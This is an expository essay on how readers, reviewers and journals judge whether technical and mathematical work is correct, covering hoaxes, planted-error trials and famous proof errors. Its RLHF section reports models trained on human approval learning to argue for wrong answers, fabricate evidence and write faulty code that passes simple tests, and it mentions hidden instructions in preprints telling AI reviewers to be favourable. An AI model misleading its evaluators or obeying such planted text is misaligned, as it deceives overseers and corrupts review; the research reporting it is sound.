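The online game arXiv vs. snarXiv tested whether people could recognize a real paper in theoretical high-energy physics from its title alone. Players saw a real title beside one that a program had generated at random, and had to pick the real one. Over six months in 2010 they made more than 750,000 guesses and were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The real title that players recognized least often was "Highlights of the Theory", which only 26% picked.

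The game is poor evidence about expertise, because anyone could play and nobody recorded what the players knew. It also showed the most misleading real titles more often, which lowered the average score. Some players did much better, including two at the University of Colorado who got 85% of 1,215 guesses right. But the game's creator pointed out that the random titles were more grammatical than the real ones, so a player who learned this could score well without knowing any physics.

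A title also contains few claims. Programs such as SCIgen and Mathgen generate whole fake papers, which give a reader far more text in which to notice that the parts don't connect. Even a perfect score in the game would show only that someone could tell real papers from fake ones, and a real paper can still be wrong.

### Length and confidence in a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 adults in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects or general trivia. Few participants had relevant specialist knowledge.

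Steyvers and colleagues measured how often participants gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore contained little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful.

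In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long versions were typically around 100 words, the short ones around 25 to 35, and the shortest gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People trusted the longer explanations more, but the added length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference too small to mean much. An opening such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence considerably.

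Warnings that an answer is uncertain help only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence more closely matched whether the answers were correct. Their own answers did not become more accurate, since they might know that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

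Help from a model or a search engine can also make people more confident in wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, using search results, a model's explanations or neither. They had little confidence in their verdicts without help, but with it their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. Overall, the time they took was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy.

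### Training a model on human approval

These weaknesses matter more if training rewards a model for exploiting them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Further training makes the first model more likely to write answers that the second one scores highly. If raters sometimes approve convincing mistakes, the first model can score higher by making its mistakes more convincing.

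In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead people. They used two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems. Thirty-five people with experience in teaching, writing or similar work had three minutes to decide whether the first model had chosen the right answer, and they could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

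Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests. A pilot study had shown that people check programs in much the same way.

| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
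| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks themselves. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators' verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The evaluators used all of their three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

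The trained models made better cases for wrong answers. Before training, a model might switch from defending one answer to defending another, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and made up more believable evidence. Its faulty programs had fewer obvious errors and were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests.

Three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words, and both models were far weaker than today's. The reward also mattered, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Training on problems with checkable answers should therefore do less to make mistakes convincing. But training that rewards a human's or another model's opinion of a proof could have the same effect that Wen and colleagues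 found.

### Recognizing a machine and recognizing a mistake

Readers sometimes look for signs that a machine wrote a text to decide whether to trust it. In late 2022, Catherine Gao and colleagues had the newly released ChatGPT write 50 abstracts for medical papers from their titles. Scientists who read a mixture of these and real abstracts recognized 68% of the generated ones and wrongly suspected 14% of the real ones. They found the task surprisingly hard.

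ChatGPT generated abstracts reporting the results of studies it had never seen, so the machine-written texts in that experiment were also unreliable. This no longer holds in general. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten answers right in the October round of First Proof, and a reader who rejected every text written by a model would have rejected all seven. Rejecting model-written texts also gives no protection against human authors' mistakes.

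In a 2025 study, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 non-experts answers to medical questions from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had already labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They also found the model's low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many were willing to follow that advice. Even if participants had recognized the model's answers, they could not have used that alone to identify the accurate ones.

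### What a reader can test without help

A reader can use two simple tests to detect an empty text. One is to ask what each symbol in an equation stands for, which would have exposed Eriksson's equation at once. The other is to delete the technical sentences from an explanation and see whether a reason is left. In Weisberg's bad explanations, only a restatement of the finding would remain. Current models seldom write mathematics this empty, so passing these tests is weak evidence that a text is correct.

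To catch a wrong claim, a reader needs something they can check themselves, which for a physical or engineering claim is often a number. Suppose a model's output includes the claim that a 3-kilowatt heater will warm a 200-litre water tank from 10 to 60 degrees Celsius in 20 minutes. Heating one litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the tank needs about 42,000 kilojoules. The heater supplies 3 kilojoules a second, so this takes nearly four hours, even if no heat escapes. The reader has to look up one constant and do some arithmetic.

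A reader can also work out what else would have to be true if the claim were right, and check a consequence that is easy to observe or look up. For example, a method that sorts any list correctly must also sort a list with repeated entries, an empty list and a list that is already in order.

For a general mathematical claim, the easiest consequence to check is often a small case, but the choice of case matters. For example, someone might claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The values for *n* = 0, 1 and 2 are 41, 43 and 47, and every value up to *n* = 39 is also prime, so a reader who tries the first ten cases will find nothing wrong. But when *n* is 41, every term is a multiple of 41, so the total, 41 × 43, is not prime, and this one failure refutes the claim despite the forty successes.

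The students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues ran into the same problem. Many of the trained model's faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a student had written. One of these programs passed only about 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its faults were easier to detect. A model is most likely to have learned to pass simple tests, so a reader should include awkward cases: zero, very large numbers, repeated values, and any value that makes two parts of a formula interact.

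Some claims have no small case that a non-expert could check. For example, a chemist or an engineer could not have tested the false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure by calculating a number or trying a simple example.

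## Relying on peer review: hoaxes and planted errors

Readers who cannot judge a technical text themselves often ask whether it has passed peer review. An editor usually sends a submission to two or three specialists and decides after reading their reports. The specialists rarely repeat experiments, and they vary in how closely they read proofs. For an outside reader, peer review works as a single verifier with its own false acceptance rate.

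Hoaxers have tested peer review by submitting nonsense papers and announcing it when a journal published one. Journals have also planted known errors in papers and counted how many their reviewers found. The hoaxes are more famous, but the planted errors are better evidence, because a hoaxer who reports one acceptance may leave out the rejections and has no sound papers for comparison.

### Credentials and deference

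In 1996 the cultural studies journal Social Text published an article by Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, arguing that quantum gravity is a social and linguistic construct. He had deliberately filled it with nonsense, jargon and political views that he expected the editors to like. The editors thought it was badly written and asked him to cut much of the philosophy and most of the footnotes. He refused, and they published it anyway because they believed it was a physicist's sincere attempt to engage with their field. Sokal then revealed the hoax in the magazine Lingua Franca.

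Social Text did not use outside referees at the time, and no physicist read Sokal's article for the journal. The case is therefore evidence about what editors do without peer review, though people often cite it as a failure of peer review. It also fits the research on credentials. In 2009 the sociologist Robb Willer gave the article to undergraduates, telling some that another student had written it and others that a famous academic had. The second group rated it as better and easier to understand.

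The Bogdanov affair is harder to dismiss because specialists did review the work. Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who presented science programmes on French television, published five papers in 2001 and 2002 in physics journals including Annals of Physics and Classical and Quantum Gravity. The papers were mainly about the initial singularity, the state from which the universe began. A referee for Classical and Quantum Gravity called one paper "Sound, original, and of interest" and expected it to be suitable after revision. Referees for two less prominent journals recommended publication or found the ideas interesting, and asked for corrections.

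The University of Burgundy relied on these acceptances to decide whether Igor should receive a doctorate. After he failed his thesis defence, his advisers agreed that he could have the degree if he published three peer-reviewed articles. He did, and received it in 2002. Roman Jackiw of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approved the thesis although he did not understand many of its points. He told the New York Times that its ideas "could possibly make sense". Ignatios Antoniadis, who had approved Grichka's thesis, later told Le Monde that he had read it quickly and indulgently and had been completely mistaken.

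Doubts became public in October 2002, after the physicist Max Niedermaier suggested in an email that the work was a spoof. He later apologized and admitted that he had not read the papers, but by then other people were reading them. In one paper, Igor Bogdanov claimed that the plane in which Foucault's pendulum swings is always aligned with the initial singularity. The mathematical physicist John Baez concluded that, since the Big Bang happened everywhere, this means only that the plane contains a point, which is true of every plane. Urs Schreiber, another physicist, reconstructed the brothers' argument as five results and found that the fourth contradicted their initial assumption.

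The brothers always denied that the work was a hoax. Assessors for the CNRS, France's national research organization, concluded that the theses had no scientific value, in a report that became public in 2010. The editors of Classical and Quantum Gravity agreed that they should not have published the brothers' paper, but never withdrew it.

At least one referee, Eli Hawkins, had seen the problem. He advised the Journal of Physics A to reject one of the papers, and wrote of one section that "almost nothing is right". But authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal, whose readers will not see the earlier report. Suppose that each journal has a 20% chance of accepting a certain bad paper, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five journals accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Knowing only that some journal accepted a paper is therefore much weaker evidence of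 its quality than knowing that the first journal to review it did.

The affair shows that referees at respected journals can approve papers without understanding them, though five papers are too few to show how often this happens. Other physicists mostly ignored the work. By 2007 databases listed six citations of the brothers' papers, four of them in the brothers' own articles. When a paper is several years old, a reader can learn more from whether other specialists have used its results than from its acceptance, but this check isn't available for text that a model wrote last week.

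### Papers assembled by a program

In 2005 three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates computer science papers at random. It uses a context-free grammar, a list of rules for replacing a placeholder with one of several pieces of text. Those pieces can contain further placeholders, and the program continues until only words are left. A tiny invented grammar shows how this works:

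- SENTENCE becomes "We confirm that THING can be made QUALITY" or "Few experts would disagree with THING".
- THING becomes "web browsers" or "the QUALITY analysis of THING".
- QUALITY becomes "stochastic" or "cacheable".

Starting from SENTENCE, the program might produce "We confirm that the cacheable analysis of web browsers can be made stochastic". The grammar guarantees that the sentence is well formed, but the program fills each placeholder independently, so nothing makes the sentence true or connects it to the next one. SCIgen's real grammar is much larger and also produces graphs, diagrams and citations.

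The students sent one of its papers to a conference they suspected of having very low standards. None of the three assigned reviewers sent an opinion, and the conference accepted the paper as "non-reviewed". After the students described the hoax on their website, the organizers withdrew the invitation to speak.

In 2008 another hoaxer, using the name Herbert Schlangemann, did receive a review of a SCIgen paper. It came from a conference co-sponsored by the IEEE, a large engineering society. The reviewer repeated the paper's meaningless claims as if they were findings and recommended connecting the ideas more clearly. Many of SCIgen's sentences are plausible one at a time, and the computing writer Stan Kelly-Bootle had warned that readers might blame the incoherence on their own limited knowledge.

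Other people used SCIgen for fraud. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé found at least 85 SCIgen papers published by the IEEE and Springer, and the two publishers eventually withdrew 122. Most came from academics in China who wanted longer publication lists. In 2021 Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac examined 243 published SCIgen papers and estimated that there were about 75 for every million papers in information science. The false acceptance rate is still unknown, because nobody has counted the SCIgen papers that reviewers rejected.

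Mathematics is also easy to imitate. Nate Eldredge modelled his program Mathgen on SCIgen, and it needs only a handful of sentence templates. *How to Write a Convincing Mathematical Paper*, on the blog ThatsMaths, attributes its success to the limited, formal language of most mathematical papers. In August 2012 Eldredge submitted a Mathgen paper to Advances in Pure Mathematics under the name of Marcie Rathke, an invented professor. He chose the journal by searching his spam folder for the most impressive title, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Alumnus Spoofs Math Journal With Computer-Generated Paper* (2012).

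The journal accepted the paper after ten days. Eldredge published the referee's report on his blog, That's Mathematics, in a post titled *Mathgen paper accepted!* The referee complained that the abstract did not convey the main idea, that the author had not explained the notation, and that a theorem among the main results had no proof. The referee also asked for fuller proofs of two propositions and for the paper to follow the journal's standard format.

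Eldredge replied in character as Professor Rathke, who agreed that the abstract "has not the slightest thing to do with the content" and conceded that a missing proof was "a slight flaw". She defended the proofs of the two propositions, which read in full "This is obvious" and "This is clear". She objected strongly only to the complaint about format, since the journal's own template used Microsoft Word. The journal required a $500 fee, which Eldredge did not pay, so the paper was never published.

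This referee noticed faults serious enough to reject the paper but treated them as matters for revision. A second journal accepted a Mathgen paper from Stefan Friedl of the University of Cologne and asked for $20 a page. Its referee had no complaints and called the results "original, new and interesting", as That's Mathematics reported in *Another Mathgen paper accepted*. The referee mentioned no theorem, method or definition, and the same comments would have suited almost any paper. Where a journal publishes its referees' reports, a non-expert can check whether they discuss particular steps and whether the authors dealt with the objections.

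### Testing 304 journals at once

Single acceptances from hand-picked journals cannot show how common the problem is. John Bohannon, a correspondent for the journal Science, therefore sent fake papers to 304 open-access journals that charge their authors a fee. He wrote a program that generated the papers from one template, which reported that a molecule from a species of lichen slows the growth of a type of cancer cell. The program varied the molecule, lichen, cell type and authors but kept the data and conclusions the same. Each paper's main claim was that higher doses had stronger effects, although its graph showed the same effect at every dose.

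When Bohannon ended the test in 2013, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still reviewing it, and 29 had not responded. About 62% of the journals that reached a decision had therefore accepted a flawed paper. Only 36 of the submissions drew comments that recognized any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

Acceptance depended strongly on the type of journal. Bohannon chose some publishers from librarian Jeffrey Beall's blacklist and others from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which was supposed to list legitimate ones. Among publishers that completed the process, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. PLOS ONE, a large journal in the directory, rejected it and was the only journal to raise the paper's ethical problems, such as missing information about the treatment of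 animals.

Critics objected that Bohannon had tested no subscription journals. He had left them out because they took too long to review papers, but without them the test could not show that open-access journals were worse. Michael Eisen, a cofounder of the publisher PLOS, argued that the fault lay with peer review in general, and pointed out that Science itself had published a badly flawed paper about bacteria that supposedly used arsenic in their DNA. The test still showed that many journals that claimed to review papers either did not do so or ignored their reviewers.

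### Hoaxes with invented data

In 2017 Peter Boghossian and James Lindsay published a hoax article in a fee-charging social science journal, arguing that the penis is best understood as a social construct. Critics replied that this showed only the low standards of one such journal. With Helen Pluckrose, the two then wrote 20 more hoax papers for journals in gender studies and related fields. When the project ended in 2018, journals had accepted seven of these papers (and published four of the seven), rejected six, and were still reviewing the other seven.

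One of the published papers was about sexual violence among dogs in parks and was supposedly based on many hours of observation. It appeared in *Gender, Place and Culture*, a journal that does use referees. Another accepted paper included a reworded passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. After readers mocked the dog-park paper on social media and journalists started looking for its author, the three revealed the project.

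Critics argued that publishing invented data proves little about a field's standards, because reviewers in all fields generally assume that authors report their observations honestly. The three also submitted no comparable papers to journals in other fields, so they could not show that reviewers in the fields they targeted were unusually gullible. Boghossian's university found that he had broken its rules on research with human subjects by experimenting on reviewers and editors without approval.

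The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz reanalysed the project in 2021. He found that papers with supposed empirical data were more likely to be accepted, and that journals with higher impact factors were more likely to reject the hoaxes. The three authors also learned quickly from the reviewers' comments. He concluded that revising the papers to meet those comments blurred the difference between a hoax and a serious paper.

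A language model can make such revisions in minutes. The revised paper may be better, or it may still have the same fault but reviewers no longer notice it, much like the output of the trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Counting the errors that reviewers miss

In a planted-error trial, the researchers know what is wrong with a paper and how many reviewers read it. Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. The journal sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, they commented on two of the weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the subject.

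The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better if they do not know who wrote the paper, or if they have to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many weaknesses they found. Some reviewers did not know they were in a study, and the groups did not differ significantly.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial at the medical journal BMJ. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing that the papers were part of a study. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing.

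| Test paper | Errors counted | Average found by a reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

The figures for the three BMJ papers come from the team's second report, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). Reviewers most often noticed the biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

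In another test, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript in 1998, and 68% did not realize that its results failed to support its conclusions, a finding that *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* also cites. In a separate study, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in the report of a clinical trial, according to an editorial summarized in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. Recognizing a discrepancy between two numbers takes little expertise, but a reader has to compare them, and few people do this unless they are looking for discrepancies.

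Training reviewers helped only a little. After a one-day workshop or a home-study course, the BMJ's reviewers found about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers ten trials up to April 2022, concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews.

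### From missed errors to wrong verdicts

A reviewer who misses 70% of a paper's errors may still reject it, because one serious error can be enough. Before any training, BMJ reviewers assessed a paper that Schroter and colleagues had made bad enough to deserve rejection. 70% of the reviewers who later reviewed another paper recommended rejecting this one, as did 58% of those who dropped out. The rest recommended something milder, such as publication after revision.

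Some reviewers also stop once they have found enough errors. One academic recalled in Times Higher Education unknowingly reviewing a test paper for the BMJ, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the journal wanted them, but the journal never asked. For a reviewer like this, the number of errors reported is weak evidence of how many the reviewer could have found.

A reviewer is much more likely to notice at least one error in a paper that has many. If, as a rough model, a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of nine errors is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. With one error, it is 29%. Two independent reviewers would find that single error about half the time, and three would find it 64% of the time.

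Real reviewers vary more than this model predicts. For the first BMJ paper, the number of errors each reviewer found had a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with about 1.4 in the model, so more reviewers than expected probably found few or no errors. Some errors are also much easier to find than others, and two reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same ones.

Even so, the calculation shows why planted-error trials may make review look better than it is for a proof with one false step. The wrong proofs in *IMProofBench* often contained just one confidently stated mistake. If a pair of reviewers misses such a mistake half the time, and the journal accepts the paper whenever they do, *f* is about 50%. With a false rejection rate of 5%, as in the earlier examples, acceptance raises the share of correct papers from 50% to about 66%. If 90% of the submissions were already correct,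 the share rises to about 94%, so most of the reader's confidence should come from the authors' record rather than the review.

All of these trials used medical papers, so the 29% is only a guess for mathematics. A referee who follows a proof line by line may do much better than a medical reviewer with a checklist, while one who reads only the introduction and the main ideas may do worse. Review also lets authors correct the errors that reviewers find, a benefit the formula leaves out. Honest mistakes have still survived in published mathematics for years.

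### Papers written by models

Unlike SCIgen, language models can now write papers that deserve to pass review. Accepting an entirely machine-written paper therefore no longer proves that the reviewers failed.

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI arranged a test with the organizers of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It submitted three papers by its system, The AI Scientist, which had proposed the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from a machine, but not which ones. They scored one of the papers 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance. That paper was about a training method that had failed to bring the expected improvement, and the workshop specifically invited such negative results. Sakana withdrew the paper before publication, as it had agreed.

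The other two papers did not pass. Sakana's staff had chosen the three from a larger number, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. Sakana judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference and that the system had made some embarrassing citation mistakes. The test showed that a model could write an acceptable workshop paper in early 2025, but it included no planted errors, so it could not show whether the reviewers would have noticed an unsound paper.

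Later that year a model-written paper passed a more selective review, at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper was about getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. The company Intology attributed it to its system Zochi, though people had prepared the figures and corrected the formatting. In October 2025 researchers at Stanford held Agents4Science, a conference at which AI systems were the main authors and did the first round of reviewing. Its 48 accepted papers provide less evidence about human reviewers, who joined only after models had screened the submissions.

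*BadScientist* (2025) comes closer to a planted-error trial. One model wrote papers with fabricated results, and other models reviewed them and often accepted them. Sometimes the reviewing models pointed out signs of fabrication and still gave scores high enough for acceptance, as the Mathgen referee had done with the missing proofs. These were 2025 models, and current ones may be better reviewers.

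A model may also have written the review. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated that models wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for models to review the paper favourably, some in white text on a white background. Even without hidden instructions, two favourable reviews are much weaker evidence than two independent checks if both reviewers relied on similar models.

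### The new rules at STOC

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 in response to AI. Its program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

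The limit of five prevents one person from submitting dozens of generated papers, but it has not kept the total down. The conference's public list contained 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in previous years. Unless the committee has found twice as many reviewers, each paper will get about half as much reviewing time as before. Some of the extra papers may be very good, since models now solve important open problems, but the committee still has to identify them.

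Publishing submissions under their authors' names gives people a reason to check what they submit, because colleagues will see it even if the committee rejects it. It also lets any specialist report an error before the committee decides. Such outside checking helps most with papers on famous problems, since few people will read the others without being asked.

The video tests whether the author understands the proof. Someone who had only copied a proof from a chatbot would struggle to explain why the main step works, and a reviewer could notice this in a few minutes. Liam Price could hardly have recorded a video for his correct proof of Erdős's conjecture, because he did not know what problem he had solved. An author can also clearly and sincerely explain a flawed proof, or rehearse an explanation that a model has written. The recording can therefore help reviewers decide which papers to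 read first, but they still have to check the proof.

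## Relying on expert acceptance: errors in published mathematics

When a good model gets a proof wrong, usually one step fails and most of the argument is sound. Mathematicians' honest mistakes are often like this, though hoaxes rarely are. Specialists have accepted such flawed proofs, taught them and built on them for years. Honest mistakes are therefore a better guide than hoaxes to how much a reader can infer when experts accept a model's proof.

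### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 and Peter Guthrie Tait published another in 1880. Both proofs were wrong, and according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) each stood for 11 years.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered one with the fewest regions. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set aside such a region, X, and coloured the rest with four colours, which is possible because the rest is a smaller map. He then had to find a colour for X. If its neighbours use only three colours, X can have the fourth. Otherwise he had to free a colour by recolouring part of the map.

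He did this by swapping two colours along a chain of regions. Suppose X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. The chain consists of the red neighbour and every red or green region connected to it through red and green regions only. Swapping red and green in this chain leaves the colouring valid, because every coloured region that borders the chain from outside is blue or yellow. If the green neighbour is not in the chain, the swap turns the red neighbour green, so X can be red.

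If the green neighbour is in the chain, the chain and X form a closed ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. A chain of blue and yellow regions cannot cross a ring of red and green ones. Kempe could therefore swap blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain without changing the yellow neighbour, then colour X blue.

All of this is correct. Kempe's mistake is in the case where X has five neighbours. One colour then appears twice among them, and he sometimes needed two swaps. A map of nine regions can show the mistake. Regions A to E surround X in order. P wraps around the outside of B, from A to C, and Q wraps around the outside of E, from A to D. P and Q meet outside A, and S is everything beyond them.

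| Region | Colour | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| X | none yet | A, B, C, D, E |
| A | blue | X, B, E, P, Q |
| B | red | X, A, C, P |
| C | green | X, B, D, P, S |
| D | yellow | X, C, E, Q, S |
| E | red | X, A, D, Q |
| P | yellow | A, B, C, Q, S |
| Q | green | A, D, E, P, S |
| S | blue | C, D, P, Q |

Swapping colours from A does not free blue, because a blue and green chain (A, Q, S, C) links A to C, and a blue and yellow chain (A, P, S, D) links A to D. Kempe used these two chains as barriers. The blue and green chain separates B from D, so the red and yellow chain that starts at B cannot reach D. It contains only B and P, and swapping its colours turns B yellow. The blue and yellow chain separates E from C, so the red and green chain that starts at E contains only E and Q, and swapping its colours turns E green. X now has no red neighbour, so Kempe would colour it red.

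Each swap is valid by itself, but together they turn both P and Q red, and P borders Q. Making the swaps one after the other doesn't help, because P was part of the fence that the second swap relied on. Once P is red, the red and green chain from E runs through Q and P to C, so swapping its colours turns C red, and X has a red neighbour again. The two fences can cross at S because both contain blue regions. With four neighbours, the two chains cannot cross because they have no colour in common.

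Four colours are enough for this map, and Kempe could have avoided the problem by starting from B, which has only four neighbours. But his proof also had to work for maps in which every region has at least five neighbours.

Percy Heawood published a larger example in 1890. It refuted Kempe's argument but left the theorem itself open, as *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out. Nobody could repair the proof, but *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) notes that later mathematicians reused parts of it. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used some of Kempe's ideas in the first correct proof of the four colour theorem. They also relied on a computer to check 1,834 configurations. Even that proof contained relatively minor errors, which they corrected in a book in 1989.

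Testing Kempe's theorem on individual maps would never have revealed the mistake in his proof, because the theorem is true. To notice it, a reader had to follow the argument for five neighbours and check whether the two swaps could interfere.

### Voevodsky's two errors

Kempe's critics had only a short argument to examine. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, worked in a field where proofs are much longer. In a 2014 article for the Institute for Advanced Study, he described two of his own errors.

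Voevodsky's 1992–93 paper on motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic information to shapes defined by polynomial equations, contained an error in the proof of a key lemma. Andrei Suslin had already found a mistake in a lemma from an influential 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, and the repair replaced one paragraph with thirty pages. Voevodsky's paper made it possible to avoid Bloch's lemma. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed the error.

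Voevodsky found the mistake in 1999–2000, while he was lecturing on the paper and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, was taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

The other error lasted longer. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published what *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014) describes as a claimed proof of Alexander Grothendieck's idea connecting two classes of objects, ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a preprint arguing that their main result could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky was sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013.

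Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not point to the wrong step in the 1989 paper, so the mistake might equally have been in his counterexample. Second, Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations. Other researchers stopped using their result, but nobody publicly challenged them on it. Anyone who found Simpson's preprint in those 15 years could have learned that the theorem was in dispute without following either argument.

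The magazine Nautilus counts these as two errors in about 60 papers, which it considers a respectable record. The true number may be higher, because one of the two was discovered only after Deligne checked every step, and few papers are checked that closely.

Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct. Model-written proofs are often hard to check and tend to resemble familiar ones. As models' records improve, readers may come to trust models as they trusted Voevodsky, and check their proofs less.

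### The refereeing of Hales's proof

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, states that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of space. In 1993 a journal published Wu-Yi Hsiang's 100-page proof. Thomas Hales responded with explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work, and most mathematicians came to reject the proof, though Hsiang stood by it.

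Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998. They reduced the conjecture to a finite list of possible counterexamples and eliminated them by computer. The Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's leading journals, assigned twelve referees instead of the usual one to three. Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar in Budapest.

The referees could follow the reasoning behind the programs but could not read all the code. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, put Hales's code at well over 50,000 lines and Ferguson's at 137,000. The proof also depended on many inequalities with little structure connecting them, so understanding one did not help much with the next. The referees found every claim they tested to be essentially correct. They reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but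 could not certify it completely.

Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review of his proof ended when the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. By then Hales, frustrated with the delay, had started a project to check every step with a proof assistant. The project finished in 2014, after more than a decade and about 20 person-years of work.

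While preparing the text for the computer, the team found a gap that the referees had missed. In the hardest part of the published proof, Hales had given an incomplete argument that it was enough to consider regions bounded by simple polygons. The repair took about 13 pages. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the most significant error they found was an error in this part, and that they corrected hundreds of small ones. They rewrote the proof extensively along the way, so the computer check does not show that the 2006 version was free of other errors.

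The referees were therefore right about the theorem and the general approach, but the proof they reviewed was incomplete. Their 99% certainty was a good guide for someone who only needed the result, but anyone who wanted to reuse the argument for another problem would have needed to know about the gap. Proofs that don't rely on computers can also have serious errors. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) describes how Sébastien Gouëzel tried to formalize a theorem of Vladimir Shchur's in geometry and found an error that took real work to repair.

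### What referees read, and whether they agree

Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and found that a mathematics paper often has only one referee. Most referees focus on the parts they expect to be difficult and anything that looks suspicious, rather than reading line by line, and they take the author's reputation into account. They rarely find a plain mistake. More often they reach a step they cannot follow, and the author then tries to fill the gap. In an earlier survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected referees to check every detail.

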